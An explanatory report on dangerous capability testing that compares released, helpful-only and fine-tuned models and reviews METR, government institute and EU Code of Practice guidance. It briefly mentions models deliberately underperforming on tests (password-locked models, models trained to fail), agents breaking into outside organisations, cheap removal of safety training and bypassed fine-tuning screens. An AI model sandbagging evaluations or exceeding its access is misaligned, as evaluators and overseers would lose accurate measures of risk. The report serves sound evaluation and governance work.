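# Fine-tuning and helpful-only models in dangerous capability testing

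## Released, helpful-only and fine-tuned models: what each test measures

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Developers run these tests on their own models before release, and government institutes and independent evaluators also run some. The results inform decisions about security, access and release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies often make conditional promises in their safety frameworks, such as adding stronger security, limits on use and real-time monitoring if a model could meaningfully help a novice create and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In 2025 several developers added such safeguards as a precaution, some because they could not rule out that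 further testing would show a new model could give this kind of help.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says the purpose of dangerous capability tests is to determine what a model enables a particular actor to accomplish and what risk it adds to the tools that actor already has. Specialists call this added risk marginal risk. A high score alone therefore does not make a model dangerous. A model that explains uranium enrichment adds very little risk if the user owns no centrifuges, but the same explanation could help a state with a civilian nuclear industry more.

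What a test measures depends on which version of the model the testers use. The public receives a released model, whose safety training makes it decline many harmful requests. Developers can also test a version with its refusals trained away, and can fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on selected data. If developers have removed hazardous skills from a model, they can measure how easily fine-tuning restores them. Whether testing standards should require these steps is an open question in AI governance.

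### When a refusal counts as a wrong answer

A grader that looks only for correct answers gives a refusal no marks. This happened with gpt-oss, a model OpenAI released for anyone to download in August 2025. One of OpenAI's biology tests asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. Human experts score about 20% on it, and the released gpt-oss scored 0.0. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, attributed the zero to refusal. The score therefore doesn't show how well the model could have answered, though anyone who took it as a measure of ability would have ranked the model far below the experts.

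How much this matters depends on the test. The same model never refused in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, so removing refusals could not have raised its scores there. Most of the company's biology tests also used questions innocuous enough for the released model to answer.

Some evaluators deliberately use questions that touch on hazardous knowledge but rarely trigger a refusal. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) tested models from 2024 on multiple-choice chemistry questions of this kind. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored about the same, at 70 to 75% accuracy. The researchers then turned the questions into open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe, and counted how often each model complied. GPT-4o complied with about half, and o1 with 10 to 15%. The knowledge test alone would not have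 shown this difference in refusals.

Innocuous questions are an easy way to avoid refusals, but picking the right option out of four is very different from guiding someone through a project, and a released model tends to decline realistic requests. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, therefore scores knowledge, resistance to misuse and the harmfulness of answers separately. A knowledge score alone overstates the risk from a model that refuses to share what it knows. If a model declines most requests but gives usable help with the few it answers, its refusal rate alone understates the risk.

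### What each version can show

Testing the released model shows what an ordinary user gets and whether the safeguards work as intended against the attacks the testers tried. People keep finding new jailbreaks (prompts that get around refusals), so Bowen and colleagues treat the result as a lower bound on the harm an adversary could do.

A helpful-only model complies with all requests, including harmful ones, so testing it shows what the model can do without refusals. Many developers train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time, which leaves them no earlier copy without refusals. They then have to make one through anti-refusal training, which is further training that rewards the model for answering requests it would have refused. This training has to preserve the model's other abilities, or the test will understate them. OpenAI reduced gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe prompts to nearly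 0% while maintaining its scores on a general science benchmark. Models described as unrestricted may still refuse some requests. Bowen and colleagues point out that this happened in some 2024 cybersecurity tests that Meta described as run "without guardrails".

Task-specific fine-tuning does more than make a model comply. The tester trains the model on examples of the kind of task in question, to find out what a capable attacker could achieve by doing the same. OpenAI calls its version malicious fine-tuning. The result depends heavily on what kind of attacker the tester assumes. Wallace and colleagues simulated one with machine-learning expertise, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. A poorer attacker would presumably get less out of the model. Training for ordinary science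 or security work can raise the same skills, even when the person doing it has no bad intentions.

Refusal training teaches a model not to share hazardous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in place. Developers can also try to remove the knowledge, either by filtering hazardous material from the training data or by "unlearning", which means training a finished model to suppress a particular skill. A relearning test checks this second kind of safeguard by fine-tuning the model on hazardous material and recording how much training it takes for the skill to return. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to a small open model and found that they could undo state-of-the-art methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one update of the model's parameters. Testers have measured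 the effort needed in steps, quantity of text and computing power, and have not settled on a standard unit.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a developer has a set of 100 questions on a dangerous subject, and human experts get 65 right. The released model refuses 50 questions and answers 60% of the other 50 correctly, for a score of 30. The helpful-only version answers all 100 and gets 60 right. After task-specific fine-tuning, the model gets 68 right.

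| Version tested | Questions refused | Correct out of 100 | Compared with experts (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 50 | 30 | 35 below |
| Helpful-only | 0 | 60 | 5 below |
| Fine-tuned | 0 | 68 | 3 above |

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) calls the difference between the released and helpful-only scores the safety gap. Here it is 60 − 30 = 30 points. The paper estimates each score by multiplying accuracy by the share of dangerous requests that the model answers, so the released model gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and the helpful-only model gets 0.6 × 1 = 0.60. Training adds another 68 − 60 = 8 points. In the paper's own measurements on the Llama 3 models, the safety gap widened as the models got larger.

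Suppose the developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that reaches expert level. The released version scores far below that level, the helpful-only version just below it, and the fine-tuned version above it. Refusals account for 30 of the 38 points between the released and fine-tuned scores, but the model only reaches the level that requires stronger safeguards with the 8 points added by fine-tuning.

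The developer could not have skipped the second test and worked out the helpful-only score of 60 from the released model's results. The released model answered 30 questions correctly and left 50 blank. The helpful-only model could answer anywhere from none to all of those 50 correctly, so its score could be anywhere from 30 to 80. The example assumes that the model does equally well on the questions it refuses and the questions it answers. Real models may not, because refusals cluster on the most hazardous topics, and a model's knowledge of those may be better or worse than its average.

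The margins are also narrow compared with the uncertainty in the scores. A score of 60 on 100 questions has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50 to 70, which includes the expert score. METR (2024), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has published an example protocol for such cases, in which the tester either repeats the tasks until the whole interval falls below the threshold or treats the model as having crossed it. Under that rule, the helpful-only version would not pass on a single run, even though its score is 5 points below the threshold. An 8-point gain from fine-tuning would also need to be tested on more questions before it could be given much weight.

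### Why access to the weights matters

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set by training. A closed model's developer keeps the weights on its own servers. Hadley (2026) explains in *Guardrails Under Test* that the developer can then change the model, limit access to it, take it offline and watch how customers use it. An open-weight model's developer publishes the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run, adapt and share the model, and nobody can recall it. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found the model excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss, which is open-weight. Users of an open-weight model can also switch off any filter the developer supplies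 with it.

For an open-weight model, the helpful-only and fine-tuned scores measure versions that outsiders can make themselves. Removing refusals can be very cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment that undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. For the largest current models, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect well-resourced groups to account for most of the misuse risk, because running and retraining such models takes substantial computing power and skill. This limits who can retrain a model more than who can benefit, since whoever retrains it can share the result. The same framework calls for developers to set more cautious warning levels for open-weight models than for closed ones, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research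 Priorities* (2026) states that any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to analyse the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning.

An attacker can retrain a closed model by using the developer's fine-tuning service, if there is one, or by stealing the weights. Fine-tuning services let customers train a model further without giving them the weights. These services usually screen for misuse, but Bowen and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers got past the screening. The developer can respond by tightening the service or closing it. Someone who steals the weights, however, is in much the same position as someone who has downloaded an open model. If a developer offers no fine-tuning service, the model's fine-tuned score is mainly evidence about how much harm a theft could do, and so about how much security the weights need. The helpful-only score is also relevant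 to ordinary chat access, because a successful jailbreak can expose some of the same abilities there.

The same pair of results can therefore support one kind of release and rule out another. Bowen and colleagues think a model that has dangerous abilities and refuses reliably may be safe to offer through a restricted service, but not to publish. They think a model that lacks those abilities may be safe to deploy even if it rarely refuses, though they would take the weak refusals as a warning to fix the safeguards before releasing a more capable successor.

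### Three requirements, taken separately

People often make the proposals for stricter testing together, but the reasons for them differ, so someone can consistently accept some and reject others.

One proposal would require developers to test a helpful-only version. The argument for this applies to both open and closed models when the released version refuses a substantial share of the questions. Bowen and colleagues want developers to report results for both versions, at least to government bodies. They also report an opposing view that a developer needs only one good argument for safety, either that the released model reliably refuses or that the underlying model lacks the ability. A helpful-only model is also a hazard that the developer must guard, and in some cases it would exist only because of the test.

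Requiring developers to fine-tune on the dangerous task means more work for them, and its value depends on who else could plausibly do the same training. Someone might support the requirement for every open-weight release and for closed models with a fine-tuning service, but see little point in it for a closed model that is well secured and has no such service. Others would say that refusals are the main thing hiding a model's abilities, so a developer that has removed them and prompted the model well has done enough. In the invented example, a developer that stopped there would be 8 points short and on the wrong side of the threshold.

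Relearning tests make sense only where a developer has tried to remove a skill, through filtering or unlearning, and counts the removal as a safeguard. They measure how much training an attacker needs to recover the skill. A fine-tuned score alone may not be enough to judge the safeguard, because it measures only the model's ability after one particular course of training. A regulator could reasonably leave relearning tests out of the general rules and ask for them only from developers who claim that their model no longer has the hazardous knowledge.

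Critics' first main objection is cost. METR designed its protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month, and Casper and colleagues, who favour testing models after modification, accept that trying every possible attack would take a prohibitive amount of computing. The second main objection is that people may mistake a fine-tuned score for the most a model could ever do. Even Wallace and colleagues, working with OpenAI's best training methods, warned that they might have fallen short of that maximum.

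## Evaluators' guidance: METR and the government institutes

METR published its guidelines for capability elicitation in March 2024, alongside its example protocol. The guidelines are relevant to both of the critics' objections. METR wanted a score for what a model could do after a plausible amount of further training, but it did not expect testers to do all of that training first. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have also written guidance, as has an international network they both belong to, but none of this guidance is binding.

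### How METR's guidelines work

In the AXRP podcast interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), METR's founder describes evaluation as closer to a protocol than to a benchmark, which is usually just a set of questions or tasks. Testers first remove trivial causes of failure on a set of development tasks, then run the real test and watch for signs that the measurement has gone wrong.

METR (2024) gives three reasons for measuring more than the model as it stands. First, outsiders can fine-tune published or stolen weights. Second, even when theft is very unlikely, users of a popular model may try many more prompts and tools than a testing team can. Third, an outside evaluator may worry that the developer has trained the model to fail the test tasks while keeping the underlying skills, and active elicitation makes such training less likely to succeed.

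METR asks testers to start with "at least basic finetuning", so that the model follows instructions, uses tools and pursues a goal over many actions. This training is general and need not include examples of dangerous tasks. The testers also give the model a command line, room to reason in writing and a way to keep track of long tasks. If several versions of the model exist, they use whichever performs best.

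The testers then run the development tasks, read what went wrong, and sort the failures by how easily more work could fix them:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. For example, a bug cuts off the instructions, or the model hands in an unchecked answer with most of its budget unspent.
- Real failures have no obvious fix. The model may reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept.
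- Tradeoffs have an easy fix for one kind of task that could cause trouble on another. A model that checks every step may run out of budget, but some tasks need the checking.

On the development tasks, the testers try to repair all three kinds of failure, either by improving the software around the model or by training it further. This further training is closer to task-specific fine-tuning, because the development tasks resemble the test. The testers may stop once they have dealt with every spurious failure and the five most important causes of failure, even if new kinds keep appearing. On the test itself, they correct only the spurious failures and any others they had already decided to patch. The remaining failures count against the model.

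METR classes ethical refusals as spurious because a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove them. Testers who cannot do that fine-tuning can either patch the run by hand and let the model continue, or count the refusal as a success. Counting refusals as successes takes no extra work, but it can greatly overestimate the model's capability. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the released model's 30 correct answers and 50 refusals would count as 80 successes, compared with 60 for the helpful-only version. This method errs on the side of caution, and a developer that thinks the result is unfair has a reason to build the helpful-only version.

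Sorting real failures from spurious ones leaves room for judgement, and a developer that wants a low score could label a spurious failure as real. METR's test for many spurious failures is whether an attentive person with no special expertise could spot and correct them. It suggests that a third party read the transcripts of failed runs, and treats a drop in score after testers exclude or repeat some runs as a sign of gaming. Testers can also try the procedure on a "password-locked" model, trained to underperform unless the prompt contains a password. A sound procedure should find the hidden ability without the password, though METR does not require this check.

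At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is large enough. Ideally, another team then tries to beat the score.

METR had not run a full evaluation this way when it published the guidelines, and it described its recommendations as informed guesses. It acknowledges that the method takes a lot of labour and can give too low a score if an easily fixed limitation never shows up as a specific failure, or too high a score if testers excuse real failures.

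### The GPT-4 experiment

In March 2024, METR published a first attempt to measure the gain from further training. The team assembled 195 tasks in 12 groups, including programming puzzles, server repairs, difficult science questions and rough numerical estimates. The tasks measured general ability to act as an agent, and few related to dangerous capabilities. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per task.

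The main series of agents ran on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The weakest used the base model, which was trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant, and succeeded on 5% of the tasks. An agent that used the June 2023 release with similarly simple software succeeded on 30%. OpenAI's post-training accounts for that gain, which was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's most elaborate agent.

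METR then changed the agent's prompts, added tools for browsing and editing files, and fine-tuned a second copy of the model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

Both scores had a margin of error of 6 points. If the errors were independent, the true improvement could have been anywhere from about zero to 16 points. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to raise a model's ability dramatically once it has had competent training as an agent, but it still expected substantial room for improvement.

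The evidence about under-trained models is much clearer. In METR's tests, GPT-4 succeeded one-sixth as often straight after its initial training as it did after ordinary product training. Developers therefore risk underestimating a model's capabilities if they test partway through development, or if their helpful-only version has had less post-training than the released one. Some of the gap may be an artefact, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model and chose some groups of tasks partly because a GPT-4 agent could already solve a few of them. These factors probably don't explain most of the 25-point difference.

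The experiment is weaker evidence about task-specific fine-tuning, because METR hardly tried it. METR fine-tuned the copy of the model that rated actions but never trained the acting model on human demonstrations, which it listed as an obvious technique it had left out. It also had to use OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which allowed only training on example answers and probably adjusted only a small part of the model. METR thought full access to the weights might have given substantially stronger results. The 8-point gain therefore doesn't show that training on the dangerous task adds little, so it isn't a good argument against mandatory fine-tuning.

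Later experience also makes it harder to assume that further elicitation would add little to a well-trained model's performance. When METR evaluated OpenAI's o1 later in 2024, a small amount of work on the surrounding software raised performance substantially. METR could not resolve the spurious failures in its ten days of access, and it could not confidently put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* refers to research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. These findings cover elicitation in general, so the separate contribution of fine-tuning remains unclear.

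### What the government institutes recommend

UK AISI has published two relevant posts. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* came out before February 2025, when the institute was still called the AI Safety Institute, and the protocol summary came later. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the federal standards agency NIST, wrote the draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) mainly for developers. That institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The newest document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), is for outside evaluators. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the European Union.

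| Guidance | Fine-tuning | Helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2024 guidelines | Recommended | Unmentioned, but testers fix refusals or count them as successes |
| UK AISI, early lessons | Recommended: the institute uses it and asks for access | Recommended: the institute asks for access |
| UK AISI, protocol summary | Unmentioned | Unmentioned |
| NIST, 2025 draft | Recommended, as one of several methods | Optional: developers should "consider" testing without safeguards |
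| International Network, 2026 | Unmentioned | Unmentioned, but evaluators record whether safeguards are on |

In its earlier post, UK AISI listed fine-tuning among its own methods and gave the example of training a model on questions and answers from the subject under test. It said that outside evaluators should have a helpful-only version alongside the one due for release, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and access to a fine-tuning service. It argued that evaluators can't judge the level of risk, or whether the safeguards are sufficient, without eliciting as much of a model's capability as possible. Even with all these methods, the institute thought it was far short of the most a well-motivated actor could achieve.

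UK AISI's later protocol summary gives a narrower list of techniques: prompts, tools such as a command line or internet access, choosing the best of several answers, scaffolds (software that guides a model through repeated steps), and groups of model copies that criticise each other's work. The list omits fine-tuning, but it is only a set of examples, so the omission doesn't mean the institute decided against it. The institute wrote the protocol to make experiments comparable across its teams. It likely left out fine-tuning because prompts and tools work on any model a team can query, whereas fine-tuning depends on what each developer allows. The summary also describes matching elicitation to the skills and computing power of different malicious actors, which would seem to call for fine-tuning when an actor could retrain a model.

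Time is also limited, because evaluators often have to finish before a planned release. The British institute's quickest tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting, and its most thorough ones took several weeks. Giving outsiders access also creates risk and work for the developer, since they could leak proprietary information and supporting them takes staff time. The institute also acknowledged that evaluators may end up with a more dangerous system than the one they received, and would need to protect it accordingly.

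An independent checklist, *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, includes helpful-only access in the minimum that developers should share with outside evaluators, and treats good fine-tuning access as a bonus. It also treats training on similar tasks as a bonus in the developer's own tests, although machine-learning researchers routinely fine-tune a model on similar tasks to find out the most it can do. Ranking helpful-only access above fine-tuning makes sense for an evaluator who has two weeks and no access to the weights, but it is harder to defend for a developer about to publish the weights.

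NIST's draft comes closest to giving developers general guidance on fine-tuning. NIST recommends getting the best possible performance on a test by adjusting prompts, improving scaffolding, fine-tuning the model "or other means". Because of the "or", a developer that only improved its prompts could argue that it had followed the recommendation. But NIST also recommends that if a threat actor could put in more effort or resources than the evaluators did, the developer should account for the gap when interpreting the results.

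NIST suggests that developers consider testing a model with safeguards, without them, and inside a finished product. It doesn't specify how to remove the safeguards. Switching off an external filter leaves the model's trained refusals in place, so two developers could both report a test "without safeguards" when only one of them had removed the refusals.

NIST advises developers planning to release a model's weights to consider offering the model through their own service first, so they can learn about its effects before publishing the weights. Its red-teaming advice covers every level of access an attacker might have, up to the model's parameters. In its appendix on chemical and biological misuse, NIST warns that someone who steals a model's weights could train the model on material the developer had filtered out, which is the risk a relearning test examines.

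These recommendations have long been in draft. NIST took comments on the second version until 15 March 2025, and Werner (2024) still called it a draft in a March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*. NIST has since issued another draft, on automated benchmark tests, and the international network based its 2026 document partly on that one.

The International Network defines elicitation broadly, as unlocking or enhancing a model's abilities after training, but its practical advice covers prompts and settings. It advises evaluators to divide their questions into three separate sets, with a handful for exploration, typically 70 to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score. Otherwise they may tune the model to the test and overestimate its abilities. The same precaution would be essential with fine-tuning, which can teach a model the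 answers outright.

The document's scope is probably part of the reason it leaves out fine-tuning. The network wrote it for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, often on small budgets, and excluded agent tests, safeguard tests and studies of how much a model helps people. Such evaluators seldom have the weights of a closed model. They can adjust prompts to reduce refusals and check the transcripts for them, but the network concedes that no robust method exists for avoiding unintended refusals. A helpful-only version would largely solve that problem, but usually only the developer can make one. The omission is therefore poor evidence that the institutes consider fine-tuning or helpful-only versions unnecessary for developers.

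### Safety margins as a substitute for fine-tuning

A developer that does not fine-tune can leave a safety margin instead. It tests the model with moderate effort, adds an allowance to the result for what further training might achieve, and compares the total with its danger threshold. NIST suggests considering such a buffer for what attackers may learn after release, and a larger one where the possible harm is more severe or less certain.

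METR's example scoring method shows how much the allowance can matter. It groups tasks into levels by how long they take a skilled person. Level 0 covers tasks of one to four minutes, and each level after that covers tasks four times as long. The tester adds the success rates at all levels to get L, then converts L into a time horizon of 4^L ÷ 60 hours. Suppose a model scores L = 3, a horizon of 64 minutes, and the threshold is two hours. If fine-tuning would add 10 percentage points to the success rate at each of five levels, L rises to 3.5 and the horizon doubles to 128 minutes. The allowance therefore moves the model from well below the threshold to above it.

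Adding a safety margin costs little. METR aimed to keep each evaluation under $2 million. It estimated that a developer running ten a year would spend $20 million, and that costs above this might become significant for the smallest frontier companies. A margin can also allow for techniques that nobody has invented yet, which no fine-tuning run can test.

The size of the margin is hard to choose. METR offered its GPT-4 results as a basis for very approximate estimates. They suggest a margin of about 25 points for a base model and 8 for a well-trained one, but the tasks had little to do with weapons or serious cyberattacks. In the earlier example, where the helpful-only model fell 5 points short of the experts and fine-tuning added 8, a developer using a 4-point margin would have wrongly cleared the model, while one using a 10-point margin would not have. The helpful-only score doesn't show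 which margin is right, so somebody has to fine-tune that model or a similar one to find out.

Regulators could let developers choose between a generous default margin and a fine-tuning test that justifies a smaller one. METR's rule for statistical uncertainty already gives testers a similar choice. Neither METR nor NIST has proposed a figure for the default margin, but METR did offer one cautious benchmark for its own protocol. It considers a substantial risk of catastrophe, meaning more than 0.1%, unlikely if a model's measured horizon is below one hour.

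METR says that a decision to publish a model's weights must account for the fine-tuning that others might do. If a developer's team spends a month trying to improve the model and makes little progress, METR regards that as moderately good evidence that nobody else will get huge gains without a large effort. But the team may have missed a simple trick, and general progress could later make the same improvement much easier. Since nobody can recall published weights, the safety margin at release has to be large enough to cover whatever people later learn to do with the model.

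## The EU code of practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes much closer to law than METR's guidelines or the institutes' guidance, which don't bind anyone. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025 as a way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must comply with the Act whether or not they sign.

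### Legal standing and enforcement

The European Commission mainly checks whether developers that sign the code follow it, while those that don't sign have to prove compliance some other way. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives the example of a gap analysis, in which a developer compares its measures with those in the code, so the code's wording matters even to companies that rejected it. Companies that don't sign may also face more requests for information and for access to their models.

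The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, claiming the code restricts innovation, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which have published some of the strongest open-weight models, are not on the list either.

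The rules on dangerous capability tests are in the safety and security chapter, which covers only the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full text with a statement from the experts who led the drafting. They assumed 5 to 15 companies would fall under the chapter and warned that the computing threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

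The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains that the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

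The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of the most advanced models received extra questions. The office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into outside organisations. Those questions covered external evaluation, among other subjects, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In September a Commission spokesperson said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

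In late November the Commission was still gathering information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter asking the EU's national leaders to ensure full enforcement, with requests for information followed, if necessary, by evaluations, market removal and fines. The letter's organisers also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Enforcement so far seems to have consisted mainly of requests for information, so it is still largely unsettled what the testing rules mean.

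The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows the AI Office to test a model itself if the developer's information is insufficient or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The detailed rules for these tests took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. CMS, another law firm, noted that a draft of the rules extended to model weights. With the weights, the office could remove a model's refusals and fine-tune it itself.

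### What the text requires

Signatories must complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. Lighter tests during development do not have to meet the same standard. The provisions most relevant to helpful-only models and fine-tuning are these:

| Provision | Main duty | Reference to fine-tuning or helpful-only versions |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix 3.2 | Use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and match relevant misuse actors | Fine-tuning is an example technique |
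| Appendix 3.3 | Test safeguards under adversarial pressure | Fine-tuning attacks are an example |
| Appendix 3.4 | Give evaluation teams adequate access | Access to the version with the fewest safeguards, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists" |
| Measure 3.5 | Give outside evaluators free access after release | Access to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, on the same condition |
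| Measure 7.3 | Compare the risk with safeguards in place and with the model fully elicited | None |

Measure 7.3 is close to the reporting Bowen and colleagues proposed. The comparison goes to the AI Office in a confidential report, and the public gets at most a summary.

### Whether a developer can avoid making a helpful-only version

Taken literally, "if it exists" lets a developer avoid making a helpful-only model. Evaluators can have the version with the fewest safeguards, but that could then be the released model with its external filters switched off, which still refuses requests. It could also be a base model straight from initial training, which has no trained refusals but may perform very badly, as METR found with GPT-4. Either substitute could produce a misleadingly low score.

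The code's glossary extends "model" to versions with limited or no safeguards, so a developer that has a helpful-only version can't leave it out of the risk assessment. But the definition seems to cover only versions that already exist, so it doesn't clearly require a developer to make one.

Other provisions make the loophole much less useful. Appendix 3.2 applies whether or not a helpful-only version exists, and a refusal that hides an ability is a clear case of under-elicitation. Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams must have the engineering support to find and fix refusals that artificially lower their estimates. A developer that has only scores from a model that often refuses could not properly make the comparison that Measure 7.3 requires.

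The code's recitals call for reading it in light of its purpose. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) applies this approach to a different part of the code, considering wording, context, purpose, proportionality and the principle that a rule should have practical effect. The same method gives a mixed answer for the phrase "if it exists". The wording creates no duty to build a helpful-only model, and proportionality favours leaving developers some choice because such a model is itself a hazard. But the test would not serve its purpose if a developer could pass off refusals as inability.

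The code is probably best read as requiring developers to measure ability without interference from refusals, while letting them choose how. OpenAI's cybersecurity tests of the released gpt-oss would meet this requirement without a helpful-only version because they produced no refusals, but its long-answer biology test would not.

Outside evaluators can't train away a closed model's refusals unless the developer gives them fine-tuning access, so the developer's decision not to make a helpful-only version limits their tests as well. The Commission has to review the code at least every two years. At the next review, it could replace "if it exists" with a duty to make a helpful-only version whenever refusals affect a substantial share of the answers.

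### Whether fine-tuning is compulsory

Appendix 3.2 lists fine-tuning after the words "such as", alongside prompt engineering, tools and extra computation. The glossary defines "including" to mean that whatever follows is the minimum required, but it does not define "such as", so a developer could presumably use another technique that works equally well.

The code also does not specify the kind of fine-tuning. Anti-refusal training, general training as an agent and training on the dangerous task would all count. In the earlier example, a developer could stop after the helpful-only model scored just below expert level and truthfully report that it had fine-tuned the model.

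The stricter part of Appendix 3.2 requires developers to at least match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in their own risk scenarios. For an open-weight model, any realistic set of attackers probably includes someone who can fine-tune. Even if most attackers lack the skill, one capable group can retrain the model and share the result. This requirement therefore makes task-specific fine-tuning close to compulsory for open-weight models, at least for weapons and cyberattack risks.

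Signatories choose their own scenarios, and the code requires only that these be "appropriate", which its glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. A developer might try to avoid its obligations by writing scenarios that involve only unskilled novices, but leaving out every skilled attacker would be difficult to justify for a model that anyone can download.

How much fine-tuning the developer of a closed model should do in testing depends on who else can retrain the model. If customers can use a fine-tuning service, the developer's tests should cover at least what the service allows. Without such a service, the main route is theft, and the developer can argue that its security is strong enough to leave thieves out of its testing. The code requires protection against at least insiders and non-state attackers, whom it defines as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity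 professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A developer that had prepared only for that group would struggle to rule out theft by a hostile state.

The code sets no budget for the misuse actors that testers must match. If a developer borrowed the €1 million figure, it would simulate a much poorer attacker than Wallace and colleagues did, since theirs could spend millions of dollars on computing alone.

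Matching these actors is only the minimum. Even a well-secured closed model needs state-of-the-art elicitation, which the glossary defines as going beyond the best practice that developers accept, so a company can't justify skipping fine-tuning just by showing that its competitors skip it. The general duty also covers cases with no misuse actor to match, such as a model that deliberately underperforms on a test. The developer of a closed model may be able to defend skipping task-specific fine-tuning, but it would need evidence that its other methods were good enough.

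Measure 4.1 adds a safety margin, which must allow for under-elicitation and for later improvements in capability. The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. It requires both the margin and good elicitation, so developers can't replace elicitation work with a wider margin, unlike in the choice discussed earlier between a wide margin and a fine-tuning test.

Appendix 3.3, on safeguards, comes closest to requiring a relearning test. It requires developers to test a safeguard more thoroughly the more a release decision depends on it. Measure 5.1 lists filtering training data as a safeguard, although its example concerns data that teaches bad behaviour, not hazardous knowledge. If a developer published a model's weights and relied on filtering to keep dangerous biology out, it would have to check whether an attacker could put that knowledge back. Fine-tuning is the obvious way to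 check, but the code doesn't say how much training a safeguard must withstand.

### The exemption for similarly safe models

Appendix 2 eases the rules for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The developer does not have to get an independent evaluation before release or give outside evaluators free access afterwards. It must still do its own testing, but it may reuse earlier work that is still appropriate.

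The earlier model must either have been on the market before the code was published or have passed a full risk assessment. The new model must not raise any materially different risk scenario or have any known difference from the earlier model that would materially increase the risk. It must also score no higher than the earlier model on light benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible or minor differences.

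Refusals could distort this comparison. Suppose the earlier model answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 60% of those right, for a score of 48. The new model answers only 50 but gets 70% of those right, for a score of 35, so it appears safer. If each model were as accurate on the questions it refused as on those it answered, removing the refusals would give scores of 60 and 70, showing that the new model is more capable.

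The glossary makes this problem worse. Its definition of "model" usually includes versions without safeguards, but when a developer compares two models under Appendix 2, "model" means a single version. A developer could therefore argue for comparing only the released versions.

The code offers some protection against such a result. The benchmarks fall under Measure 3.2, so the rules on elicitation apply, and the developer must allow a wide enough margin for measurement error. Models may also refuse few questions on knowledge tests if the questions are innocuous. But the rule about known differences does little if the developer never looked for them. Where helpful-only versions of both models exist, running the benchmarks on them would solve the problem with little extra work.

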